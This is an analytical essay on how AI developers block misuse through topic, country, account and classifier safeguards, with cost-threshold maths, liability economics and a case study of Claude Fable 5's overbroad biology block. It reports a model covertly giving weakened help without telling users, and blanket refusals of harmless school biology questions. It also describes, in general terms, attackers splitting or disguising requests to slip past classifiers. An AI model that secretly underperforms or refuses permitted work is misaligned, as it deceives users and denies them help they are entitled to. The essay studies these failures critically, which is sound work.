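# Broad and targeted blocking in AI misuse prevention, and who bears the cost of mistakes

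## What it means to block broadly or narrowly

Companies that build AI models try to stop people from using them to cause serious harm, such as by making a biological weapon or breaking into a hospital's computers. They do this in two ways. A *broad block* (or coarse block) restricts everyone who shares one easily seen trait, such as a topic, country, nationality or account type. *Targeted detection* (or fine-grained detection) judges each request, conversation or user and aims to stop only the harmful ones. Both methods stop some people who mean no harm and miss some who do.

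Suppose a nurse in an emergency department asks a model how soon a child who has chewed castor beans might fall ill. Castor beans contain ricin, a poison with a history of deliberate use. A topic block on toxins stops the question regardless of who asks it or why, but leaves the nurse free to ask about anything else. A country block depends only on location. If the hospital is in a country that the company does not serve, the nurse gets no help with ricin or with next week's rota, while a would-be poisoner in a permitted country can still ask about ricin. An account rule depends on how the nurse signed up. The hospital's account, which the company has vetted, might get a full answer, while the nurse's personal account, opened yesterday, might not. A targeted detector relies on the wording of the question. This one probably gets through, because the mention of a child's symptoms suggests a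 medical purpose. But nurses also ask things like "what dose of ricin is fatal?", and the detector has very little evidence to separate them from a poisoner, who would type the same thing.

Of the four, only the account rule uses the fact that the person asking is a nurse, and only if someone has verified it.

Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, combine several of these methods, and both offer strong models in a stricter form for the public and a looser one for people they have vetted. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. Version 5 of both came out in June 2026, and the current version, 5.2, came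 out in November. OpenAI released its current general models, described in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the same month. Its *trusted access programmes*, which give vetted people or organisations looser safeguards, include the two tiers for security teams described in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

### Unit, signal and action

A company chooses what to judge, what evidence to judge it by, and what to do next. These are separate choices, but arguments about AI safeguards often treat them as one.

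The *unit* is what is being judged: one request, a conversation, an account, or a whole population such as the residents of a country. A larger unit provides more evidence, which helps because someone planning a cyberattack can split it into fifty questions that each look harmless alone. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it began keeping all traffic to them for 30 days, partly to catch attacks of this kind. A mistake also does more harm when the unit is larger, because a nurse whose account is wrongly blocked loses every answer instead of just one.

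The *signal* is the evidence the company relies on, which can be the subject of the question, the user's location, their identity, or the intent they express. The subject is easy to identify from the text but is almost no evidence of motive. Expressed intent is closer to what the company wants to know, but anyone can type "I am a nurse". Identity is harder to fake, but checking it takes work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI as moving towards identity anyway, with less emphasis on restricting what its models can do and more on verifying who gets the most sensitive abilities.

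A block aimed at one group can end up applying to every user if the provider can't reliably identify the group's members. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. ERP Today's *Anthropic's Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reports that Anthropic said it could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

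Developers can also combine signals about the topic and the account. OpenAI refuses a wider range of cybersecurity help to accounts it assesses as higher risk, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The company trained this adjustable boundary into GPT-6 Astra itself, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Two people can therefore send the same words to the model and get different answers, because OpenAI's assessment of each account determines how broad the topic block is.

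The *action* is what the company does when a safeguard is triggered. It can refuse the request, delay the answer, suspend the account, or use a *fallback*, which sends the blocked request to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the current arrangement. In most Claude applications, flagged cybersecurity questions go to an older model called Opus 4.8, and flagged biology questions go to Opus 5. Developers who use the model through its programming interface (API) have to set up the fallback themselves. So one user can get a weaker answer and another a refusal, even when the safeguard flags the same prompt for both.

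Anthropic argues for fallback on the grounds that an answer from Opus is a far better experience than no answer. That is probably right for the nurse, since a less capable model can still explain castor bean poisoning. The argument is weaker for a drug designer, who wants help with the hard part of the work. Opus can't do that part, which is why it is safe to send the request there.

Interruptions do more damage in the middle of a long task. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on. In OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task where a safeguard intervened, according to a note in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. OpenAI warned that the checks on Astra might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running jobs and work with no obvious link to cybersecurity.

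At launch, Fable 5 also gave deliberately weakened help with prompts about building highly capable AI, without telling the user. *Behold Mythos!* (2026), an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, quotes the policy analyst Dean W. Ball calling this "shockingly hostile". Anthropic soon switched to an open refusal or fallback. There was also a practical reason to object to the hidden weakening. Users might never find out about it, so they wouldn't know to complain or go elsewhere, and anyone trying to count the mistakes wouldn't find out either.

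### One classifier, many widths

Much of this blocking runs on *safety classifiers*, smaller AI systems that read requests or answers and decide whether the main model may respond. A classifier examines requests one by one, but it can block broadly or narrowly depending on what its makers train it to catch. Anthropic has changed the breadth of its classifiers twice while keeping the same basic method. It had long used them to stop a narrow selection of questions about biological weapons. For Fable 5, it widened them to cover most questions about biology and chemistry. Then in August 2026 it rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it to let through many more everyday health and classroom questions, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests.

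Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the setting as a boundary on a range from plainly benign to plainly harmful requests. Requests on the harmful side go to the weaker model. At launch, the boundary was far into the benign part of the range. Even now, the blocked side includes a *safety margin*, a band of probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks out of caution.

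According to the same post, Fable will now do more clinical tasks but still hands toxicology to Opus 5. The nurse's question about a poisoned child is both. Whether Fable or Opus 5 answers it depends on the classifier's rules and training examples, and probably on the question's wording.

The boundary has also shifted in cybersecurity. Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, which earlier safeguards restricted. It is not allowed to write exploits, the code that turns a vulnerability into a break-in. Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect around 60% fewer interventions per session. Some of that drop comes from a classifier that is better at telling requests apart, and some from Anthropic's decision to permit a category it used to block. The announcement doesn't break the drop down by cause, so the 60% figure is a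 poor measure of how much the classifier improved.

A block can also apply to many people while taking away little. When Fable 5.1 came out, Anthropic stopped letting new API accounts edit Claude's earlier turns in a conversation while keeping the record of its reasoning, a technique some people use to copy a model's abilities into a rival model. The rule covers every new developer, honest or not, but Anthropic expects it to disrupt only a small number of customers' own integrations once it extends to everybody.

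### Two kinds of mistake

A *false positive* is a legitimate request or user that a safeguard blocks, such as a nurse who asks about castor beans. A *false negative* is a harmful request or user that gets through, such as a poisoner who poses as a nurse and learns the dose.

Engineers often use these terms more narrowly. Anthropic defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside the scope the company gave it. By that definition, sending a vaccine researcher's virology question to Opus 5 is not a false positive, because Anthropic meant to block virology, even though the researcher loses the better answer. (Anthropic uses the wider sense in the same post when it says that blocking almost all biology at launch would produce many false positives.) Only the wider sense allows a fair comparison between broad and targeted blocks, because under the narrow one a company could eliminate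 its false positives by declaring everything in scope.

False negatives depend on all the safeguards around a model. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio (2026), an outside tester, asked the model for help getting around the screening that DNA manufacturers apply to orders. An early variant with OpenAI's biology classifiers switched off refused only 2.1% of the requests, while variants with full production safeguards refused all of them. After SecureBio reported the gap, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request even without the classifiers.

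SecureBio also used a benchmark called BioTIER, which tests whether a model refuses hazardous biology questions and answers benign ones. Without the benign questions, a model that refused everything would get the top score.

The number of false positives a safeguard produces depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of requests or users that are harmful. If one ricin question in 10,000 comes from a would-be poisoner, a topic block on ricin stops 9,999 legitimate questions to catch that one. The true base rate is hard to determine because a company mostly learns about the misuse it catches.

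The *refusal rate on production traffic*, the share of real use that a safeguard blocks, is much easier to measure than the false-positive rate. The two are close only when misuse is so rare that nearly all the blocked traffic was legitimate. The refusal rate also averages over people with very different needs. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, while they were blocking almost every biology question. The overall rate could be that low because most sessions have nothing to do with biology, but the rate for a biology teacher may have been closer to 100%.

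### Why biology and cybersecurity are hardest

Knowledge or work is *dual-use* if it serves both beneficial and harmful ends, which is common in biology. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research that isolated the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. Anthropic uses both examples to explain why its classifiers have difficulty with dual-use requests. A request for help with this kind of work can look the same whether it comes from a drug company or a poisoner.

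Better models make the overlap worse. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into a patient's cells. The model beat specialised protein software without explicit training for the task. Anthropic argued that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. The test is weak evidence for that claim, since by the company's own account shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting. But it does show why a developer would have trouble permitting gene therapy while forbidding virus design.

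Security work, too, can help attackers as well as defenders, because fixing a flaw in a program and exploiting it both start with finding it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes security as one of the clearest areas where progress can strengthen defences and also introduce new risks.

Biology and cybersecurity cause AI developers more trouble than other dual-use subjects, such as locksmithing, because a single miss could do much more damage. Anthropic gave the possibility of catastrophe as its reason for blocking so much biology at launch. Both fields also attract sophisticated actors who know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research, so expressed intent is least reliable in the users a developer most wants to stop.

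In cybersecurity, developers can at least draw a line between finding a vulnerability and exploiting it. OpenAI argues in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6 that broad access has important safety benefits, because in its tests the model was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks. Fable 5.1's rule draws the same line. Companies pay penetration testers to attack their systems, and these testers need working exploits as much as criminals do, but Fable 5.1 sends their requests to Opus.

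## How error costs and rare misuse decide what to block

A company that receives a question about ricin doesn't know whether a nurse or a poisoner typed it. At best, it can estimate the probability of harm and choose the action with the lowest expected cost. Computer scientists study this problem as cost-sensitive learning, and the same rule applies to both broad blocks and targeted detection.

### The threshold

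Call the probability that a request is harmful p. Call the cost of a false positive C_FP and the cost of a false negative C_FN, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. If the company blocks the request, it makes a mistake only if the request was legitimate, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it answers, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Blocking is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

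which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this threshold for any decision between two classes. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If missing a harmful request is 999 times as bad as refusing an innocent one, the threshold is 0.1%, and the company should block a request that is 99.8% likely to be innocent. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate. A safeguard can therefore be justified even if most of the people it stopped were innocent, so a critic has to show that the company got the costs or the probabilities wrong.

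Only the ratio of the two costs affects the threshold, because doubling both leaves it unchanged. The company therefore has to decide how many wrong refusals it would accept to stop one more harmful request, but it doesn't need a dollar figure for a poisoning. Elkan points out that the costs can be in time or illness as well as money, as long as the company measures them all from the same baseline. If it counts a nurse's cancelled subscription as a cost of blocking and the same subscription as a benefit of answering, it counts the same money twice. Elkan found a mistake of this kind in the cost table published with a set of German loan data.

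A broad block applies the rule using only the question's topic as evidence. The company gives every question about ricin the same p, the base rate for ricin questions, which was 1 in 10,000 in the earlier example. It therefore blocks all of them or none. Blocking is right only if a miss is more than 9,999 times as bad as a wrong refusal.

A targeted detector starts from the same base rate and adjusts it for other evidence in the request. It multiplies the odds of harm in the whole group by how much more often that evidence appears in harmful requests than in legitimate ones. Suppose nurses mention a child's symptoms 20 times as often as poisoners do. The odds for a question that mentions them drop from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 200,000. If poisoners ask for the fatal dose ten times as often as everyone else, the odds for that question rise to about 1 in 1,000. A company that thinks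 a miss is 20,000 times as bad as a wrong refusal would block both questions if it knew only the topic. With the extra evidence, it would answer the question about the child but still block the one about the dose, even when a nurse asks it.

According to Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, doubling the share of harmful cases has the same effect on the decision to block as doubling the cost of a miss or halving the cost of a false positive. Two companies that disagree about a block may therefore agree about how bad a poisoning would be, but have different guesses about how many poisoners there are.

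### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a medical test is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, and 1 person in 10,000 has the disease. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) explains that someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. There are so many more healthy people than sick ones that false positives far outnumber true positives. The *base-rate fallacy* is the mistake of judging a result by the test's accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is.

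Axelsson applied the same arithmetic to software that monitors computer networks for break-ins. He imagined a small installation producing a million log records a day, with two intrusions that each affect ten records. That is a base rate of 2 in 100,000. If the software caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on 1 in 100,000 harmless records, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it raised a false alarm on 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be. The detection rate makes much less difference. At the lower false-alarm rate, cutting detection from 100% to 70% reduces the share of real alarms from 66% to 58%.

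The installation is hypothetical and Axelsson calls his probabilities subjective, but the result depends only on intrusions being rare. The payments company Stripe gives a similar example from commerce in its guide *Payment fraud detection*. If 0.1% of transactions are fraudulent and a system wrongly blocks 1% of the legitimate ones, it blocks ten times as many honest customers as fraudsters.

Axelsson mainly worried that a security officer would stop responding to alarms if half of them were false. Automatic blocking doesn't depend on an officer's trust, so an AI company can accept a much higher share of false alarms, provided that missed misuse would do enough harm. Axelsson's concern applies again if the company asks people to review flagged conversations or suspends accounts based on a single flag.

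Taking a classifier's score at face value can lead to the same fallacy. Suppose a company trains a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and the classifier gives a question a 90% chance of being harmful. If only 1 in 10,000 real requests on the topic is harmful, the same evidence implies a chance of about 0.09%. Elkan proved a general formula for this correction. The formula assumes that harmful and harmless requests each look the same in use as they did in training, but attackers have every reason to make harmful requests look different.

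### Ten million requests

Suppose a company receives 10 million requests, of which 500,000 concern a dangerous topic and 50 of those are harmful. It can block the whole topic, or it can use a detector that catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.05% of all traffic. These numbers are invented, except that 0.05% matches the refusal rate on production traffic that *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports for a system built at Anthropic.

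| Safeguard | Harmful requests it stops | Legitimate requests it stops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Detector | 45 | about 5,000 |
| Detector after attackers adapt | 15 | about 5,000 |
| Topic block | 50 | 499,950 |

Fewer than 1 in 100 of the detector's blocks stop a harmful request, which is Axelsson's point again. The topic block does far worse. It stops five more harmful requests than the detector but also blocks about 495,000 more legitimate ones, or about 99,000 additional false positives for each additional harmful request stopped.

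The best choice depends on how many false positives are as bad as one miss. If the number is below about 111, the company should use neither safeguard, because even the detector blocks about 111 legitimate requests for each harmful one. If it is between 111 and 99,000, the company should use the detector, and if it is above 99,000, the company should block the topic.

The detector would catch 45 of the 50 cases of misuse on its own. The topic block catches the other five, but adds 99,000 false positives for each. A company that considers a miss as bad as 50,000 false positives would therefore do better with the detector, even though the block averages only 9,999 false positives per catch and is better than doing nothing.

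If attackers learn to get past the detector and it catches only 30% of the harmful requests, the topic block stops 35 more of them than the detector does, with about 14,000 extra false positives for each. The company that considers one miss as bad as 50,000 false positives should then switch to blocking the topic.

Such a fall is plausible. Axelsson describes a test for the US defence research agency DARPA in which detection rates dropped sharply when the software met attacks it hadn't seen before. Cunningham and colleagues accept that no defence is perfectly robust and that adversaries typically develop new attacks. Neither source supports the specific figure of 30%.

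The detector's false positives matter much less to this choice. If it blocked 0.38% of traffic, the rate for Anthropic's earlier system, it would wrongly stop about 38,000 requests, and each extra catch from the topic block would still mean wrongly stopping about 92,000 more. A company considering giving up targeted detection should therefore worry most about the detector's catch rate. That rate is harder to measure than the false positive rate, for the same reason that the base rate is hard to determine.

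Suppose a wrong refusal costs a user $1 worth of time, and a successful attack would cost the world $1 trillion. If one missed request in 10 million leads to such an attack, a miss costs $100,000 on average, and the topic block is slightly better than the 90% detector. If the chance is one in 20 million, a miss costs $50,000, and the detector is clearly better. Probably no one can estimate that chance to within a factor of two.

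The company also has options between these two safeguards, because it can lower the score at which the detector blocks. Suppose a looser setting catches 48 of the 50 harmful requests and wrongly stops 50,000 legitimate ones. Each of the three extra catches adds 15,000 false positives. A full topic block would catch the last two harmful requests, but each would add about 225,000 more false positives. At $100,000 per miss, the topic block costs less than the strict setting but about twice as much as the looser one. So comparing a topic block with only one detector setting can make the block look better than it is.

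Anthropic's safety margin is a looser setting of this kind. It helps only if the detector ranks the remaining harmful requests as more suspicious than most legitimate ones. If the last two attackers write exactly like vaccine researchers, the company can't catch them without blocking the researchers too.

### Fallback and evasion

These figures treat every false positive as a full refusal. The user loses less with a fallback, where a weaker model answers instead. If that answer is worth 90% as much to the average user, C_FP falls to a tenth of what it was. The topic block is then better than the 90% detector once a miss is as bad as about 9,900 full refusals, down from 99,000. The company that considers a miss as bad as 50,000 refusals should now block the whole topic, even though its detector works well.

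That is a strong argument for combining broad blocks with fallback, but it depends heavily on the 90% figure. Elkan notes that costs can vary from case to case. An average over all users hides the loss to a drug designer who needs the stronger model, because many more users have easy questions.

Fallback can also help the poisoner a little. A harmful request that the company catches then has a cost of its own, which we can call C_TP. Ling and Sheng show how to handle this by subtracting the cost of the right decision from the cost of the wrong one, which gives a threshold of

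C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN − C_TP).

If the weaker model helps a poisoner half as much as the stronger one does, each catch prevents only half the harm. The topic block would then be justified only if a miss were at least as bad as about 19,800 refusals.

Other mild responses work the same way. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a first classifier that uses little computing and sends suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one instead of refusing them. A false positive at that stage only uses some extra computing, so the first classifier can flag freely. For network security, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every alarm or ignoring them all.

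Evasion weakens the case for a broad block. The table counts all 50 harmful requests as stopped by the topic block, but some attackers will disguise the topic or break the question into innocent pieces. If ten of them succeed, the block stops 40 requests, fewer than the 90% detector, and has 100 times as many false positives. The detector is then the better choice, however harmful a miss is. Compared with the 30% detector, the block still stops 25 more requests, with about 20,000 false positives for each additional request stopped. Most honest users won't try to evade the block, so it will keep refusing their requests even after attackers have learned to avoid it.

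An attacker can also take the question to another company's model. In that case, the block or the detector stops the request but not the poisoning. Stopping a harmful request is therefore worth less with either safeguard, which favours the one with fewer false positives.

### When someone else pays

So far, the company has weighed every cost in full, whoever bears it. In reality the nurse bears most of the cost of a wrong refusal, and the poisoner's victims bear most of the cost of a miss. Suppose the company bears a share a of C_FP and a share b of C_FN. If it considers only its own losses, its threshold is

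aC_FP / (aC_FP + bC_FN).

When a and b are equal, the company chooses as it would if it bore all the costs, even if both shares are only 1%. It blocks too much when a is smaller than b, because its threshold is too low, and too little when a is larger.

Suppose one miss costs society as much as 50,000 false positives, which makes the 90% detector the best choice. If the company bears 10% of the cost of a false positive and 50% of the cost of a miss, it will act as if a miss were as costly as 250,000 false positives and block the topic.

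Legal scholars have long had this worry about internet platforms. Wu (2011), in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity*, considers a message board that is liable for what its users post. Its advertising income hardly depends on any single post, so it "loses little or nothing" by deleting a risky one, while the author loses the post's entire benefit. The board may therefore delete a true report of corporate wrongdoing along with an invented rumour.

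Evidence suggests that platforms do behave this way. A Hoover Institution essay concludes from twenty years of experience that platforms facing legal risk for users' speech routinely err on the side of taking it down. According to *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026), copyright filters in the US and the EU went from missing infringements to blocking too much, because platforms wanted to avoid lawsuits. In the terms used here, b rose while a did not. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) extends the concern about strict liability to generative AI, but adds that courts may treat generating content differently from moderating it.

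How well the comparison fits probably depends on how an AI company charges. Under a flat monthly subscription, the company loses no revenue by refusing a request unless the user cancels, and it saves some computing. A company that charges by the amount of text loses a sale when it refuses. Lost customers and bad publicity put some pressure on companies that block too much, but Wu doubts this can solve the problem, partly because users often lack information and real alternatives.

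Companies can also have too little reason to block. In their survey of liability law, Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) explain that someone who expects to pay for only a fraction of the damage takes too little care. That person might pay only a fraction because nobody can identify them as responsible, because the damage exceeds their wealth, or because it is spread so thinly that victims don't bother to sue.

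A catastrophe would cost more than a company is worth. A company worth $1 billion can lose at most 0.1% of a $1 trillion loss. If it also bears half the cost of its false positives, it will treat a miss as being as bad as 100 false positives, when for society it is as bad as 50,000. At that ratio, on the earlier numbers, even the detector isn't worth using for the company. The largest developers are worth more than $1 billion, but a bad enough attack would still cost more than any of them could pay.

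So the same company may block too many requests that could embarrass it in the press, because it bears most of the embarrassment, and too few that could contribute to a catastrophe, because it would bear little of the loss.

Making companies liable raises b, but full liability can lead to too much blocking if a stays low. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) models a platform that charges firms for access to its users and can spend money to detect and block harmful firms. Without liability, the platform spends too little when harmful firms can't be made to pay for the harm they cause. With very high liability, it may spend too much, because it doesn't take full account of what the firms gain. The best level of liability may therefore be lower than the harm the firms don't pay for. In the basic model, the platform never blocks a safe firm by mistake. In AI, the harm to wrongly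 blocked users would be another loss that the company could neglect, so the case for stopping short of full liability may be stronger.

### The cheapest avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi asked who could prevent a loss most cheaply, rather than who bears it. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) argue that, on grounds of efficiency, the law should put the costs of accidents and pollution on that party. Schäfer and Schönenberger reason that if people could bargain freely in advance, they would arrange for that party to prevent the accident. Since bargaining is usually too costly, courts should place the loss on that party directly, whether the injurer, the victim or someone else.

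The user can often fix a single false positive with the least effort. The nurse can add "my patient is a child" in a few seconds, which is much less work than retraining a classifier. But if 499,950 people each spend a minute rewording their questions, they lose more than 8,000 hours in total, and the company may be able to fix the problem once for all of them. Rewording also works only if users know that a safeguard has intervened and that their wording triggered it. It doesn't help someone the company has blocked because of nationality. In some cases a hospital could do better than either the nurse or the company by verifying all its staff at once.

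The victims of a miss can do almost nothing to prevent the loss, but the company can, and so can others, such as the DNA manufacturers that screen orders. For some biological attacks, better screening might be less of a burden than blocking half a million biology questions. The idea of a cheapest avoider fits less well here, because it suits cases in which one party can prevent the loss alone. Dividing the loss into fixed shares doesn't solve the problem. Schäfer and Schönenberger show that each party then takes too little care, because it saves only its own share of any loss it prevents.

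When it isn't clear who the cheapest avoider is, Calabresi and Melamed would put the cost on the party that can most easily pay someone else to prevent the loss. For false positives, that looks like the AI company, because it already deals with every user and could pay hospitals to verify their staff. Half a million strangers can't easily organize to pay for a better classifier. Calabresi and Melamed treat the distribution of wealth as a separate reason for choosing who bears a cost, so a society might want the company to pay even where the nurse could avoid the mistake for less.

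## Blocking almost all biology questions on Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it sent almost every biology question to an older model. Anthropic said at launch that it wanted to release Fable safely and soon, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Dianne Penn, an Anthropic head of product management, called the approach "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Two months later the company loosened the block for everyday questions, but it still blocks most professional research.

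Unlike Anthropic's earlier classifiers for weapons questions, the new ones were triggered by a request's subject. Anthropic's pre-release test report, the *System Card* (2026), lists the subjects: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, attempts to copy the model, and the development of frontier AI. In Anthropic's apps, a notice told users when Opus 4.8 had answered in place of Fable 5. If a blocked API request had no fallback set up, it failed and returned a code giving the reason. Anthropic wrote that it had put coverage first to launch sooner and would work on precision afterwards.

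### An average of under 5%

The launch figure of fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions is probably accurate, but it is a poor guide to how often a biologist will lose access to Fable. If 40 of 1,000 sessions involve biology and only those 40 trigger a fallback, the average is 4%. A safeguard that interrupted sessions at random could have the same average, but a biologist would then lose Fable in about one session in 25, rather than in every biology session as happens with the topic block.

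The 5% also covers every classifier, including the ones for cybersecurity, so biology alone accounted for less. It is a share of sessions, not requests, so a session in which one question out of sixty went to Opus counts the same as one in which all sixty did. An automated job that fails at its third step counts once, even if the user loses the whole job.

The measured rate also falls when people adapt to the block. A biology teacher who learns in the first week that Fable blocks her questions may switch to another company's model, and each session she moves there lowers the rate even though the block hasn't changed.

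Averages also hid Fable 5's refusals in results from firms that test AI models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, collects these results. One firm, Vals AI, scored Fable 5 twice, first letting Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable refused, then counting every refusal as a failure. Fable's score on the firm's overall index barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank fell from second to 94th. Vals AI also reported that Fable refused nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions the firm asked.

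The GPQA scores also show roughly how much a fallback helps. The gap of about 38 percentage points comes from questions that Fable refused and Opus then got right. When Opus stepped in, a student with a hard exam question lost almost nothing, rather than the whole answer. That supports pairing a broad block with a fallback, at least for questions that the weaker model can already answer.

The blocking seems to have affected longer tasks more. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable results, evaluators reported that Fable refused about 35% of the tasks and switched to Opus partway through. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable did alone and 17.6% on tasks diverted to Opus. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the switch may not explain the whole gap. However, Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% of the tasks that Fable had done alone, which is no better than the pass rate on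 the diverted tasks.

### A test with 120 exam questions

The best evidence for individual subjects is a small independent test called *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*. The tester took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and sent them to Fable 5 one at a time through Claude Code, asking for only the letter of the answer. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of the 120 questions. Opus 4.8 received the same questions for comparison and answered all of them.

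| Subject | Questions blocked on Fable 5, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The blocked questions included one about a change in the environment that favours tall giraffes and one about how long the body takes to restore phosphocreatine, an energy store in muscle, after hard exercise. Neither answer seems likely to help someone poison people.

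The overall rate of 36% means little, because it depends on which subjects the tester chose. The rate was 72% for the four subjects in biology, chemistry and medicine, and a test of only philosophy questions would probably have given a rate near zero.

The rates for single subjects are more useful, but each is based on only 15 questions. The tester emphasised that the safeguards blocked high-school biology more often than virology, the subject they were presumably meant to catch. That difference could easily be luck, because a gap this large in either direction would turn up about one time in ten even if the classifier treated the two subjects alike.

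The evidence that Fable blocked most high-school biology questions is much stronger. A classifier that blocked only three-quarters of them would have about a 1% chance of blocking 15 in a row. None of the 45 questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics was blocked, which is good evidence that the block rarely affected those subjects but doesn't show that it never did. If the true block rate were 5%, all 45 questions would still get through about one time in ten.

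The test has other limits. The first 15 questions in a file are not a random sample, and few people phrase their own questions like an exam. The test also covered only one setup at one time, and the tester warned that Anthropic could retune the classifier without changing the model. Still, the results fit Anthropic's description of the block and Vals AI's findings, so the broad pattern is credible even if the exact percentages aren't.

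Vals AI reported nearly 100% refusals on cybersecurity questions, but the safeguards let through all 15 of the exam questions on computer security. The tester suggested that the cybersecurity classifier might detect code and practical operations rather than concepts. Anthropic's launch announcement supports this, describing the classifier as covering exploitation and other offensive tasks. If so, Anthropic had blocked only certain activities in cybersecurity, so a student could still ask how a firewall works, but had blocked biology as a whole subject, including questions about how natural selection works.

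In this test, Claude Code responded to blocked questions with an error that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy, rather than sending them to Opus. According to DeepLearning.AI's article, Claude Code normally switched to Opus by itself, so the difference may come from running it through a script. The error was misleading as well as unhelpful, because it suggested that a question about giraffes had broken a rule. The tester pointed out that one such error could halt a larger job in which several AI agents work together.

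### Compared with what?

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz defended the launch in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, arguing that critics should have compared a Fable that handed some questions to Opus with the realistic alternative, which was using Opus for everything. On his view, the block left biologists no worse off, because their questions were already going to Opus before the launch.

This is a good reply to the claim that the launch made biologists worse off, at least where the fallback worked, but it is a weaker defence of how broad the block was. If the classifier had let school-level biology through in June, teachers and students would have had the better model two months earlier.

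Anthropic argues that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed Fable for everyone by "weeks or months". The more precise safeguards arrived about two months after launch, although the US government's order took the model offline for part of that time. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic could have exempted school-level questions sooner with a rougher fix. Such an exemption would not be simple, because an attacker could disguise a dangerous question as homework.

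### How Anthropic narrowed the block

Anthropic announced the change on 7 August 2026. It had spent several weeks rewriting what it calls the classifier's constitution, the rules that separate allowed content from blocked content. The new version described harmless uses in detail so that the classifier would not block them. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes.

Anthropic then made new training data based on the new rules and retrained the classifier on it. Retraining was necessary because a classifier learns what to block from examples. If every example of a question about blood tests is labeled as one to block, the classifier will keep blocking such questions until it is trained on examples labeled harmless. Finally, the company checked that the retrained classifier would still "generally" trigger on harmful requests and on dual-use research.

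Users could now ask Fable to interpret their lab results, explain their symptoms or help them study biology, and usually get an answer from Fable itself.

Biology fallbacks dropped 85% in Anthropic's tests, but a user's total interruptions would fall by less if some came from other classifiers. Suppose a chat app has 100 fallbacks a day and 80 of them concern biology. An 85% cut in biology fallbacks would remove 68 of the 100. In a coding tool where only 20 of the 100 concern biology, the same cut would remove 17. Programmers interrupted mostly by the cybersecurity classifier would have seen little change.

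An 85% cut in biology fallbacks might not help virologists either. If 10 of every 100 fallbacks came from professional researchers, Anthropic could cut the total by 85% and leave all 10 in place. People with everyday questions gained most from the cut, but the fallbacks had probably harmed them least, since Opus can explain a blood test well.

Anthropic has also described the 85% in two ways. In August, it described the figure as the fall in all biology-related fallbacks. In September, when it released Fable 5.1, it described the figure as the fall in fallbacks on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. These are different quantities. If 90 of every 100 biology fallbacks came from elementary questions and those fell by 85%, while the 10 from researchers remained, the overall fall would be about 77%. Both descriptions can be right only if elementary questions made up nearly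 all the fallbacks, which may well be true on products with a large general audience.

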